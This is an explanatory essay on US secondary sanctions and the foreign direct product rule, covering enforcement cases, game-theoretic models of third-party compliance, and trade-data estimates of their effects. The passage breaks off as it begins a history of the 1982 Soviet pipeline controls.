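# Secondary Sanctions and Extraterritorial Export Rules as a Remedy for Uneven Enforcement

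## How the United States extends its rules to foreign firms

Governments use secondary sanctions and extraterritorial export controls to try to make foreign companies observe their trade restrictions. The United States is the main user of both. A secondary sanction penalises a foreigner for dealing with a country under restriction (the target), such as Iran, even when the deal takes place entirely outside the United States. Extraterritorial export controls, mainly the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), put goods made abroad with American technology under US licensing. Both tools address the same weakness in trade restrictions. A state that restricts trade (the sender) can easily bind its own firms, but firms in other states (third parties) remain free to sell to the target.

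Suppose a chip factory in China buys its etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, from a company in California. The US government starts requiring a licence for such sales and refuses to grant one, so the Californian company withdraws. Japan has no matching rule, and some months later the factory orders a similar machine from a Japanese manufacturer. The factory may have waited longer and paid more, but it has its machine, and the Californian company has lost a customer. Replacing a withdrawn supplier in this way is usually called backfilling. It depends on uneven enforcement, where some states apply a restriction fully and others apply it weakly or not at all.

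Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, noted that US rules already largely barred American toolmakers from supplying advanced chipmaking equipment to China, while Dutch and Japanese firms faced looser rules. The difference was greatest in servicing. The machines need frequent, complicated maintenance, and Dutch and Japanese firms could still service those already installed in Chinese factories. The Biden administration pressed both governments to align their rules with US rules but, by Suri's account, did not fully succeed. When such persuasion fails, a country can try to apply its own rules directly to the foreign firms.

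### Primary and secondary sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury and in its present form since 1950, administers most US sanctions. It ordinarily uses primary sanctions, which bind the citizens, firms and territory of the country imposing them. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) says these sanctions apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. The programmes for Cuba, Iran and North Korea also cover certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Foreigners also break US law if they cause an American to violate sanctions, a provision that matters greatly to foreign banks.

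The best-known product of this system is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN list, which has thousands of names. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list and must block, or freeze, any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. The owner keeps legal title to frozen money but cannot move or use it. The same rules apply to any company that is at least half owned by listed persons, counting their shares together, even if the company itself is not listed.

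Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealings with a target that have no connection to the territory or citizens of the country imposing them. Primary sanctions prohibit an American bank from financing a cargo of Iranian oil. They do not bind a Turkish bank that finances the same cargo for a Turkish refinery in lira, but the US Treasury may still be able to penalise it. According to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), only a few programmes, such as the one for Iran, once gave explicit authority to do this, but it has since become more common. Most other programmes have always allowed OFAC to add foreigners to its sanctions list if they give "material support" to someone already under sanctions.

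### A secondary sanction, step by step

Most programmes take their legal authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign economic dealings after declaring a national emergency. Congress can add to this authority, as it did with the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA). In other cases the president acts alone. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) describes one example, Executive Order 14114 of December 2023, in which President Biden gave the Treasury power to sanction foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry.

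Officials then have to find that the foreign bank took part in a "significant" transaction. Neither the Iran rules nor the Russia guidance sets a monetary threshold. The eCFR's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2012) let the Treasury weigh the size, number and frequency of the payments, their type and commercial purpose, whether managers approved them, how close the bank stood to the blocked party, and what the target gained. A bank that keeps an account for a blocked Iranian client is at greater risk of such a finding than one that handled the client's money through several intermediaries. For Russia, OFAC's *Frequently Asked Question (FAQ) 1151* (2024) adds the use of deceptive practices to a similar list.

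The Iran rules also cover conduct "in any location or currency", so avoiding the dollar does not protect a bank. They treat a bank as acting knowingly if it should have known what it was doing. The Russia order is stricter because, according to Cleary Gottlieb, the Treasury need not show that a bank acted knowingly or even carelessly. Cautious banks cannot work out how much business would be safe, and many will conclude that no amount is.

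The United States usually warns foreign firms before penalizing them, and the warnings may change more behavior than the penalties do. According to OFAC's *FAQ 207*, Treasury officials briefed more than 120 financial institutions and bank regulators in over 60 countries in the two years or so after CISADA became law, and the overwhelming majority of those institutions changed their practices. This is the Treasury's own account, and it doesn't include figures for the business Iran lost. Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in April 2026 that two Chinese banks had received letters threatening secondary sanctions if the Treasury could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts. The law firm Steptoe (2026) described the warnings as also reaching institutions in Hong Kong, the United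 Arab Emirates and Oman.

If the warning fails, the Treasury can impose a lighter or heavier penalty. The lighter ones apply to correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at US banks to make dollar payments. When a Turkish importer pays a Korean exporter in dollars, the money ordinarily moves between such accounts in New York, although neither company does business there. Under the Iran rules, the Treasury can limit the volume of payments through an account, confine it to purposes such as personal remittances, forbid trade finance, require the US bank to approve every transaction in advance, or prohibit the account altogether. The heavier penalty, available under the Russia order among others, is to put the foreign bank itself on the SDN list.

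On 31 July 2012, the United States barred its banks from opening correspondent accounts for Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, and gave any that already held such accounts ten days to close them. OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012) accused the two foreign banks of continuing to serve Iranian banks that others had dropped. The law firm White & Case noted that US banks did not have to freeze the two banks' assets or reject every transaction involving them, although OFAC expected extra vigilance. A bank under such sanctions still has its deposits and its business in local currency, but it can no longer offer customers a direct route for dollar payments. A customer who imports oil or machinery therefore has good reason to look for another bank.

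When a company is added to the SDN list, any US bank that receives a payment meant for it must put the money in a frozen account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The company's majority-owned subsidiaries are blocked too. Screening software at banks in other countries flags the new name, and those banks must decide whether to keep serving the company, because doing so could expose them to secondary sanctions. The penalty thus spreads to institutions that have never dealt with the company. After Executive Order 14114, banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia delayed or refused Russia-related payments, according to press reports cited by Cleary Gottlieb.

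The same logic does not apply to a firm with nothing to lose in the United States. Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, counted 976 companies that the US government listed between February 2022 and January 2025 for helping Russia evade sanctions. About 60 percent had no website, which suggests that they were probably set up for evasion, and new firms appeared as the government listed old ones. One Indian company made more than 1,500 deliveries of goods with military uses. Timofeev, who directs the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow, concludes that the sanctions probably raised the cost of these goods to Russia without stopping the supply.

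No large multinational appears among the 976, which Timofeev takes as a sign that the threat deters big firms. It may well do so, but a sender might also leave a big firm alone because punishing it would do too much damage, and a count of listings cannot separate the two explanations. Fortune (2026) reported in late August, four months after the letters to Chinese banks, that the Trump administration had so far refrained from sanctioning any major Chinese bank or business with ties to the US financial system. The next section presents formal models of how a third party weighs such a threat and when the sender will carry it out.

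### Why BNP Paribas paid a fine

Paris-based BNP Paribas received the largest sanctions penalty in history after agreeing in 2014 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the older Trading with the Enemy Act. That charge was narrower than newspapers often suggest when they describe the case as the United States punishing a foreign bank for foreign business. It covered 2004 to 2012, when the bank knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. The Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* puts the total penalty at $8.9736 billion, of which $8.8336 billion was forfeiture and $140 million a fine.

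Prosecutors had a case against BNP Paribas because the money went through the US financial system, which the bank had worked hard to hide. For Sudan, it used a chain of "satellite banks", smaller institutions that disguised the involvement of both BNP Paribas and its clients. As early as August 2005, a senior compliance officer warned staff at the bank's Geneva subsidiary that this arrangement amounted to getting round the US embargo. In 2006, after US banks had blocked some Cuban payments, staff removed the references to Cuba from the payment messages and sent the money again as a lump sum.

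BNP Paribas had therefore broken primary sanctions by using American banks. As Timofeev explains, US authorities treat a dollar payment between foreigners as falling under US jurisdiction because it passes through a correspondent bank in the United States. A fine or prosecution requires some such link, but a secondary sanction does not. If BNP Paribas had handled an Iranian client's business in euros and wholly inside Europe, prosecutors would have lacked that link, but from 2010 the Treasury could still have threatened the bank's correspondent accounts under CISADA. According to the *Note on Secondary "CAPTA" Sanctions*, a bank that conducts "sanctionable" business of this sort has not necessarily violated US law.

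A penalty for violating American sanctions can affect a foreign bank much as a secondary sanction would. As part of BNP Paribas's settlement, New York State's financial regulator made the bank suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines at fault. Timofeev counted 293 civil penalties that the Treasury imposed between 2009 and 2025. Foreign companies outside American groups received 71 of them and paid almost 96 percent of the money, most of it from a handful of large European banks. Those banks now have a strong motive to stop doubtful payments before any official asks about them.

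### Export controls on foreign-made goods

Whether US export controls apply depends first on the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items "subject to the EAR" include everything physically in the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some goods that foreigners make abroad.

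An item that is "subject to the EAR" is covered by the regulations, but whether it needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Many everyday goods do not need one. This changes if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that can receive controlled items only under a licence. An Entity List entry is milder than an SDN listing because it restricts what the organisation can buy but does not affect its bank accounts.

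The de minimis rule can bring a foreign-made good under the EAR because of its American parts. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) sets the usual limit for those parts at 25 percent of the item's value, and at 10 percent for a small group of destinations that includes Iran and Cuba. Only "controlled" content counts toward the limit, meaning American parts that would themselves need a licence to go to that destination.

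If a Malaysian company sells a measuring instrument for $50,000, it might contain $9,000 of American parts that need a licence for Brazil and $6,000 of American chips that do not. When the instrument is bound for Brazil, its controlled share is 18 percent (9,000/50,000), which is too low for the EAR to apply. Both the parts and the chips need a licence for Russia, so the same instrument bound for Russia has a controlled share of 30 percent (15,000/50,000) and is subject to the EAR. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives a similar example of a Chinese-made product in which an ordinary American chip counts once the product is bound for Russia. Some goods have no minimum share. A single American integrated circuit is enough to make certain chipmaking machines bound for China subject to US rules, unless an exclusion applies.

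Misjudging whether the EAR covers a product can be expensive. After one of its customers was added to the Entity List, Applied Materials, a US maker of chip equipment, moved assembly and testing of some products to South Korea to keep the business. Its staff reasoned that the Korean work made the machines Korean goods, but that test comes from import law and is not in the EAR. BIS treated the machines as American. In February 2026, the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the legal maximum (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

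A chip from a factory in Taiwan may contain no American parts, so its de minimis share is zero, but the factory probably could not have made it without American machines. The FDPR is meant for such cases. An item must meet both of the rule's tests before it becomes subject to the EAR.

The first test concerns the product. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) sets out two ways to meet it. The item can be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as a chip laid out with controlled US design software. Or it can come from a plant in which some "major component" is the direct product of US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can be enough. Some versions of the rule also require the item to belong to a listed category.

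The second test, which concerns the destination or end user, is met if the seller has "knowledge" that the item is going to a named country, or that a named organisation will buy it, use it or otherwise take part in the deal. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes an awareness that something is very likely. BIS's chart *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out twelve combinations of the two tests, including versions for Russia, Iran, supercomputers and chipmaking tools.

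For example, a processor for training AI models might be made in Taiwan on a production line that includes an etching machine an American company developed with controlled technology. That machine counts as a major component of the required kind. The processor is also powerful enough to fall in BIS's category for advanced computing chips. It therefore meets the product test of the advanced computing version of the rule.

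Whether the manufacturer needs a licence then depends on where the processor is going. If a German company buys it for a data centre in Frankfurt, the sale does not meet the destination test, so this version of the rule does not apply. If a company in Shanghai buys it, the sale meets the test and the Taiwanese manufacturer needs a US licence. The manufacturer also needs one if the data centre is in Frankfurt but the buyer's parent company has its headquarters in Beijing, because this version covers such companies worldwide. The US government may still grant the licence. Miller & Chevalier report that in January 2026 it moved from presumptive refusal to case-by-case review for some advanced chips, on conditions that include security and testing.

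Suppose the same line produces a cheap chip that manages a phone's battery. The chip is in no advanced category, so the advanced computing version of the rule does not cover it, and a phone maker in Shenzhen can buy it without the US government's permission. A sale to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, would need permission because Huawei's entry on the Entity List is marked with footnote 1. For organisations with that mark, the product test covers any item made with the specified technology or equipment, even if the item is not advanced.

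In June 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assessed a penalty of about $36 million against Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, under a US export rule introduced in 2020. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had supplied German sensors and automotive software for the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. The rule applied because equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology were major components of the plants that made these products. BIS blamed the violations on a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared.

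### The legal argument over jurisdiction

The Bosch penalty shows how the foreign direct product rule differs in law from a secondary sanction. Under the rule, the US government asserts jurisdiction over a foreign good, so a company that ships it without a required licence has broken US law and can be fined. A secondary sanction withdraws access to the American market, and a bank can lose its US accounts without having broken any US law. In practice, both tools depend on the United States' ability to deny access to its market and technology. If a foreign company has no assets in the United States and refuses to pay a fine, the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot send officers to its factory, but it can put the company on the Entity List and cut it off from American technology.

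Many governments object that both tools violate their sovereignty. International law generally lets a state make rules for conduct on its own territory and for its own nationals wherever they are. It also recognises other grounds, such as conduct abroad that threatens a state's security, though lawyers disagree on how broadly these apply. A Turkish bank's lira payment to an Iranian exporter, for example, happens outside the United States and involves no Americans. The objecting governments argue that Turkey's government should decide whether the country trades with Iran, and that if the United States uses penalties to decide this, it makes Turkish policy without Turkey's consent.

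The United States argues that secondary sanctions do not order foreign firms to do anything. On this view, a Turkish bank can choose between dealing with Iran and keeping its account in New York, and the United States decides only who may use American banks. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* gives this argument some support. The court held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to. It also declined to treat the US trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

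That case, however, concerned an embargo on the target itself, and it is harder to say whether a state may use its market to control a third party's trade. A bank that cannot survive without dollars has no real choice. The US reply is strongest when the penalty is a closed account, which is simply a refusal to do business. It is weaker for an SDN listing, where the US government freezes a foreigner's existing property over conduct outside the United States. Many third countries also have trade agreements that promise them access to the US market, so the US government has to rely on the national security exceptions in those agreements.

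The United States needs a different defence for the FDPR, because here it does claim authority over the foreign transaction. It argues that the controls follow American technology, which left the country subject to American conditions, and that anyone who wants to avoid them can build a factory without that technology. Critics answer that jurisdiction applies to territory and persons, and that a machine does not remain American after a Taiwanese company has bought it. This objection is stronger against the Huawei version of the rule, which dates from 2020 and has no exception for machines bought earlier, so an owner may face conditions that did not exist when it signed the contract.

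Some governments that object have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their own firms to comply with another state's extraterritorial measures. A company can therefore face a penalty at home for obeying US rules. China has taken a similar approach. According to Suri, by April 2026 its State Council had issued a directive authorising countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial measures.

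## When a threat against a third party works: models and estimates

A foreign company that receives an American warning has to decide how to respond, whether or not it accepts US jurisdiction. Its decision depends mainly on how much business it does in each country and how seriously it takes the threat.

### A firm's choice between two markets

Suppose a firm earns V(sender) from its access to the sender's market and V(target) from its dealings with the target. It believes there is a chance p that the sender will shut it out if those dealings continue. If the firm complies, it keeps V(sender) and gives up V(target). If it refuses, it keeps V(target) and has a 1 − p chance of keeping V(sender) as well. Complying is the better bet when

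V(sender) > V(target) + (1 − p) × V(sender),

which simplifies to

p × V(sender) > V(target).

A bank that makes $40 million a year from its American business and $2 million from Iranian clients should drop those clients if it thinks the chance of being punished with the loss of its American business is above 5 percent (2/40). The threat would therefore work even if the US Treasury carried it out only one time in ten. A refinery with $1 million at stake in the United States and $2 million in Iran would lose less from certain punishment than from complying, so no threat of this kind will change its behavior. Many of the small Chinese refineries that buy Iranian oil are roughly in this position.

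A milder penalty has the same effect only if it is more likely to be imposed. If the Treasury would only restrict the bank's correspondent account, the bank would lose a quarter of its American profits, or $10 million, and could accept a risk of up to 20 percent. In practice, a cautious bank may give in at a much lower risk, because losing dollar payments could ruin it and the formula uses only average gains and losses.

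The firms with the most to lose are often the hardest to punish. If a giant bank's managers expect the Treasury to spare it because sanctions would damage American companies and markets, the probability they assign to the bank being sanctioned, p, may be close to zero even if it has billions at stake.

### When the target must lose two markets

Even if a threat works on many firms, the target may not give in. *Extraterritorial trade sanctions* (Janeba, 2023) models this wider problem as a game between three countries, with the United States, the European Union and Iran in mind. The target decides whether to pursue a harmful activity, such as building a nuclear bomb, which is worth B to it after costs. The other two states, here the sender and the third party, both suffer if it goes ahead. Each can threaten to stop trading with the target, which would cost the target c1 if the sender stopped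 and c2 if the third party did. The two states announce their policies at the same time, the target then chooses, and the states carry out any threat it ignored.

If B is larger than c1 and c2 together, the target goes ahead whatever the others threaten. Below that level, Janeba distinguishes three cases, depending on whether B is smaller than both losses, between them, or larger than each. With c1 = 4 and c2 = 5, they work out as follows:

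| Value of the activity to the target (B) | Threats that stop it |
|---|---|
| 3 | Either state's threat alone |
| 4.5 | The third party's threat alone, but not the sender's alone |
| 6 | Only both threats together |
| 10 | None |

When B = 6, the target gains more than it would lose from either market alone, but less than it would lose from both. If only the sender threatens it, the target loses 4 to gain 6 and goes ahead. The sender then suffers the harm and loses its own trade as well, so it would have been better off making no threat. If each state expects the other to stay out, both stay out. If each expects the other to join, both join, the target backs down because it faces a loss of 9, and all three countries go on trading. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice, but the two states are better off in the second.

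The third party has no reason to undercut the sender in that second outcome, because its own threat protects it from the harm. It is tempted to do so when the threat has failed and the states have to stop trading. According to *International Economic Sanctions and Third-Country Effects*, a Bank of Canada paper, a country that stays out of sanctions benefits, while reducing the target's losses and increasing the sender's.

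If the sender doubts that the third party will join, it can threaten extraterritorial sanctions, Janeba's term for secondary sanctions. Janeba assumes that the third party's firms would then all choose the sender's market over the target's, so the target stands to lose both the sender's and the third party's markets, just as if the third party had joined willingly. The threat damages the sender's reputation and causes trade disputes even if it succeeds. It is still worth making if, for example, the target's activity would do the sender harm worth 5 and the quarrel with the third party would do it harm worth 2. But if the sender and the third party each made an ordinary threat, they would achieve the same result without the quarrel, so in this version of the game extraterritorial sanctions only make up for a failure to coordinate.

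The assumption that firms always choose the sender's market is a strong one. Janeba cites the sanctions that Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt imposed on Qatar in 2017 to cut its trade with the rest of the world. The four states found little support elsewhere, Qatar's economy did not suffer much, and they lifted the sanctions in 2021. Even American threats can fail, as when the United States threatened firms building the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. The German state of Mecklenburg-Pomerania set up a foundation, with money from the Russian company Gazprom, that helped shield the firms, and the builders completed the pipeline.

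### How much leakage the threat can survive

In Janeba's game, a state either trades with the target or stops completely. Real compliance is usually partial. A simple extension, which is not in Janeba's paper, is to let a share s of the third party's trade with the target continue despite the sanctions. The target then loses c1 + (1 − s) × c2, and it gives up the activity only if this is more than B. With the same numbers as before:

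4 + 5 × (1 − s) > 6, so s < 0.6.

The pressure fails once more than 60 percent of the third party's trade leaks. In general, this limit is (c1 + c2 − B)/c2, so it falls as B, the activity's value to the target, rises. At B = 8, a leak of just over 20 percent defeats the sanctions.

Leakage below the limit does not change the target's decision. The sender can therefore ignore some firms like the refinery, as long as firms like the bank handle enough of the trade. But if refineries like this one handle 70 percent of the third party's trade with the target, the sender can fail even if every bank complies.

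Leaked trade may also be worth less to the target than ordinary trade, because smugglers and intermediaries take a cut. If the target gets only three-quarters of the usual benefit from it, the limit rises from 60 to 80 percent. Timofeev finds that US listings probably raised the cost of military goods to Russia without stopping the supply. That does not necessarily mean the listings failed, therefore. Whether higher costs are enough depends on B, which outsiders can rarely estimate well. Assuming an all-or-nothing decision also exaggerates the importance of a single threshold, since many targets can scale an activity down instead of abandoning it.

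### Why verification reduces the need for coercion

An ordinary threat works in Janeba's first game because the other states can check whether the target has stopped the activity, and they keep trading with it only if it has. Janeba thinks this reasonably describes Iran's nuclear programme while International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had access to Iranian sites.

The second half of Janeba's paper adds an activity that outsiders cannot verify, such as sponsoring terrorism. Other states cannot offer trade in return for ending an activity they cannot check, so they can only try to leave the target with less money to spend on it. Janeba assumes that a target earns more when it trades more, and spends part of the extra income on the harmful activity. Under this assumption, sanctions help only while they are in force, and a third party that keeps trading with the target continues to provide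 income for the activity.

Janeba combines this with a bomb programme so valuable to the target that even joint sanctions will not stop it, so the sanctions can only reduce the other activity. With the third party still trading, the sender prefers extraterritorial sanctions when

harm avoided by a complete cut-off − cost of the quarrel ≥ sender's gain from trade ≥ harm avoided by the sender's own sanctions.

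The sender's trade with the target must be worth giving up if everyone stops, but not if the sender stops alone.

Suppose the unverifiable activity harms the sender and the third party by 10 units each when both trade with the target, 8 when only one does, and 4 when neither does. The sender gains 3 from its trade. If it stops trading alone, it loses 3 and avoids only 2 units of harm. If it also coerces the third party into stopping, and loses 1 from the resulting quarrel, it loses 4 in total and avoids 6.

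Whether the sender needs extraterritorial sanctions depends on the value of the third party's own trade. If this is also worth 3, the third party will join willingly once the sender has stopped, because it gives up 3 and reduces its harm from 8 to 4. If the trade is worth 7, it will refuse. Extraterritorial sanctions are then the only equilibrium, and the third party's trade stops. Compared with having no sanctions, the third party loses 7 in trade and avoids 6 in harm, so it is worse off by 1 even though it dislikes the activity as much as the sender does.

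This is how Janeba explains the US decision in 2018 to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and threaten companies that kept trading there. The growth of shale drilling had reduced America's interest in Iranian energy, while Europe still imported much of its energy. Janeba also argues that President Trump attached little value to his international reputation, so he had little to lose from the quarrel with Europe.

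The evidence for this account is thin, and Janeba calls it circumstantial. Trump's low concern for reputation is largely an inference from his "America first" policy, which included the sanctions themselves. Survey answers on terrorism do not show a growing difference between the two sides. The share of people worried about an attack rose between the two survey periods by 15 percentage points in the United States and 22 in Germany. The energy argument is firmer, but Janeba traces the decline in US energy imports over about 15 years, so it cannot by itself explain why the policy changed in 2018.

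Janeba acknowledges that a target cut off from trade may also become more aggressive, because its leaders want to unite the country and make the hardship easier to accept. Sanctions would then increase the harm they were meant to reduce.

Janeba also considers paying the target to stop. This can work for a verifiable activity, even one too valuable for sanctions to deter, as long as it harms the other two states together more than it benefits the target. Paying is riskier if the target also has an unverifiable activity, because the target may spend the money on that.

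Verification therefore matters to third parties as well as to the target. If everyone can see that the target has stopped, the sender can let its partners trade with the target and has less reason to threaten their firms. This is one reason the difficulty of verifying limits on AI affects whether such threats could uphold them. Verification does not remove the need for coercion, though. When B = 6, the activity is fully verifiable, but a third party that refuses to join can still defeat an ordinary threat.

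### Whether the sender will carry out its threat

Janeba assumes that states carry out their threats. But a sender that shuts out a foreign bank loses that bank's business and cannot undo the forbidden trade. If the two sides don't expect to deal with each other again, the sender gains nothing from punishment. Han (2012), in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions*, found that secondary sanctions are not credible in a game played once but can become credible in a repeated game. How strictly the sender enforces them then depends on how much the parties rely on each other economically and how likely they think the relationship is to continue.

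Repetition can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the sender loses 3 by punishing a bank today but gains 1 in every later round because the example makes other banks comply. If the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, the expected future gain is 9 (0.9/0.1), and the sender should punish. At 50 percent the expected gain is 1, and the sender should let the bank off. The sender breaks even at 75 percent. A bank that expects a new president to drop the policy next year therefore has reason to doubt the threat today.

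Han (2018), in *The role and welfare rationale of secondary sanctions*, argues that coercion can help the third party. Some governments want the target to comply but find it too costly to keep up sanctions voluntarily, particularly if the target has made only some of the concessions they want. An outside threat commits them to maintaining the sanctions. In the game with B = 6, such a threat would move a hesitant third party from the bad outcome to the good one. In the example where the third party gained 7 from its trade, coercion would still leave it worse off. Han's argument therefore applies only to governments that value the result more than the trade they give up, which may or may not include those that complain of coercion.

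According to Janeba, the main difference between the two models is that the sender only threatens secondary sanctions in Han's equilibria but carries them out in Janeba's. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because "carried out" in Janeba's game means that the third party's trade with the target stops. All the third party's firms choose the sender's market, so none of them is shut out. Neither model accounts for cases such as Bank of Kunlun, which lost access to US correspondent accounts in 2012. A firm in that position may have misjudged p or decided that its business with the target was worth the penalty.

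*Sanctions, sanctions-busting, and secondary sanctions* (Secrieru and Berkok, 2025) focuses on the dealings between the target and a third party that helps it evade sanctions. Its model includes the gains and losses of the sender, the target and the third party, and produces a full range of equilibria consistent with real cases. The model is therefore flexible, but it cannot predict the outcome of a new case without good estimates of those gains and losses.

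Successful threats are easy to overlook. In Lacy and Niou's model in *Economic Sanctions*, targets that are likely to give in do so when threatened, so senders mostly impose sanctions on targets that will resist. Something similar probably happens with secondary sanctions. A bank that drops its Iranian clients after a visit from Treasury officials never appears on a list of penalties. Studying only punished firms will therefore make the threat seem weaker than it is.

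### What trade data show

Trade statistics can reveal some of this hidden compliance. Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov (2022), in *The Extraterritorial Effects of Sanctions*, combined data on manufacturing trade among 224 countries and territories from 1980 to 2016 with the Global Sanctions Database, which covers more than 1,000 cases since 1950. They used a gravity model, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if trade between them is costly. The model compares each pair's trade across years, controlling for trade agreements and for changes in each country's total exports and imports. It also includes each country's domestic sales as a baseline for measuring the effect on foreign trade.

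Their estimates imply that complete trade sanctions reduce trade between the sender and the target by about 31 percent, and the target's trade with third countries by about 6.4 percent. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they compare these effects to two-way tariffs of 7.55 percent and 1.33 percent, respectively. The effect on third-country trade is much smaller for any one trading partner, but it applies to every country except the sender.

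The 6.4 percent estimate is consistent with backfilling. The model's controls remove the extra trade that third countries pick up because the sender has left, so the estimate measures only how much harder it has become to trade with the target. A third country's total sales to the target may still rise. The figures also cover only manufactured goods, which excludes crude oil, Iran's most important export.

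The estimate also does not isolate the effect of secondary sanctions. It compares how much third countries trade with a target during complete trade sanctions and at other times, whether or not the sender threatened anyone else. The cases include New Zealand's embargo on Argentina in 1982 and the embargo that Burundi's neighbours imposed on it in 1996, neither of which relied on threats to foreign firms. Some of the decline in trade may come from the target's lack of money or from third countries' own disapproval of the target.

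Kwon and colleagues also found that senders' trade with third countries grew by 8.9 percent. They suggest that senders may offer third countries better trade terms in return for support, or impose sanctions partly to win markets from the target. The growth is weak evidence of motive, because senders may have been expanding their trade for other reasons.

A simulation of the US embargo on Cuba estimates how much these effects reduce national income. It applies the average estimates for all complete sanctions to 1989 trade, so the results are not direct measurements of what happened to Cuba. In the simulation, the loss of American trade alone reduces Cuba's real income by 1.27 percent. Adding the effect on its trade with all other countries raises the loss by nearly half, to 1.84 percent, because Cuba trades far more with them than with the United States.

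Third countries lose very little in the same simulation. Canada's real income falls by 0.0004 percent and Mexico's by 0.0009 percent, while the effect on Spain is too small to show at four decimal places. All three had objected to US pressure over Cuba. The largest losses, in small countries near Cuba such as Haiti, are less than 0.01 percent. If the simulation also includes the rise in senders' trade with third countries, the United States gains 0.09 percent and most other countries gain too.

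*Identifying and quantifying the extraterritorial effects of sanctions* (Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2024), the final version of the study, estimates effects separately for each of Cuba's trading partners. Most countries outside the embargo traded less with Cuba, but its economic allies and close neighbours traded more. An earlier version, *Much Ado About Nothing?* (Syropoulos and Kwon, 2023), found that the effects also differed between exports and imports. The losses were again large for Cuba and small for everyone else, so the final version suggests that third countries' motives for opposing such sanctions may be "more political and legal than economic".

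That conclusion fits the sovereignty objections to both American tools, and it suggests that trade concessions alone would not have satisfied Canada or Spain. But a national total can hide heavy losses for a few companies, which may have influence with their governments. Cuba is also a very small market, whereas third countries that had to give up trade with China could lose a great deal and would then have serious economic objections. American policy towards Cuba has also changed since the data end. According to CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, the United States has now applied to Cuba the legal machinery it developed for sanctions on Russia.

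### Retaliation and substitutes

The simple formula assumes that a firm faces only one threat, but a blocking statute in its home country can add another. Suppose the bank with $40 million at stake in the United States also earns $100 million at home, and sees a 10 percent chance of losing that income if it complies with US sanctions. Complying would then cost it $2 million in lost business and an expected $10 million in penalties at home. The bank would comply only if it put the chance of American punishment above 30 percent (12/40), compared with 5 percent (2/40) without the blocking statute.

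The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA, 2026) describes China's recent countermeasures as a new phase, in which the exchange of sanctions and countermeasures pushes other states to choose between rival economic blocs. Retaliation against the sender, by contrast, makes punishment more expensive for the sender, so firms may lower their estimate of p even if nobody threatens them at home. Janeba's cost of quarrelling with the third party covers trade disputes but is fixed, whereas in reality each side can raise it in response to the other.

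The models also hold the value of each market constant. *Secondary sanctions mechanism revisited* (Han 2021), a later study of North Korea, partly moves beyond this by modeling a target whose weapons technology advances over time. The sender's importance can also change. If the bank finds other ways to make payments and its American business shrinks from $40 million to $10 million, the risk it can accept rises from 5 to 20 percent. At $2 million or less, it can ignore the threat.

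Some evidence suggests that governments look for such alternatives. Using data from 1990 to 2020, Davis and Ma (2025), in *Sanction Spillover and Trade Diversification*, found that states spread their trade across more partners when sanctions disrupt their trade networks. This does not show that they trade less with the sender. New suppliers of ordinary goods are also much easier to find than replacements for the dollar or advanced chipmaking machines. A threat therefore loses its force more slowly when the sender's product is harder to replace.

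## The Soviet pipeline and the Cuba and Iran laws: allies refuse, 1982 to 1998

In the early 1980s, the United States tried to delay a pipeline that the Soviet Union was building to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The pipeline would be about 4,650 kilometres long, with turbines driving the compressors that moved the gas. The best available turbine design used a rotor from the American company General Electric (GE) that was hard to replace, and the United States tried to use this as leverage. West European governments wanted the gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders for industries short of work. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would expose its allies to Soviet pressure and earn the Soviet Union billions of dollars a year to spend on Western technology.

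### The pipeline controls

Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American companies from selling it equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. GE could no longer ship about $175 million of rotors and other parts to John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which were building the pipeline's turbines.

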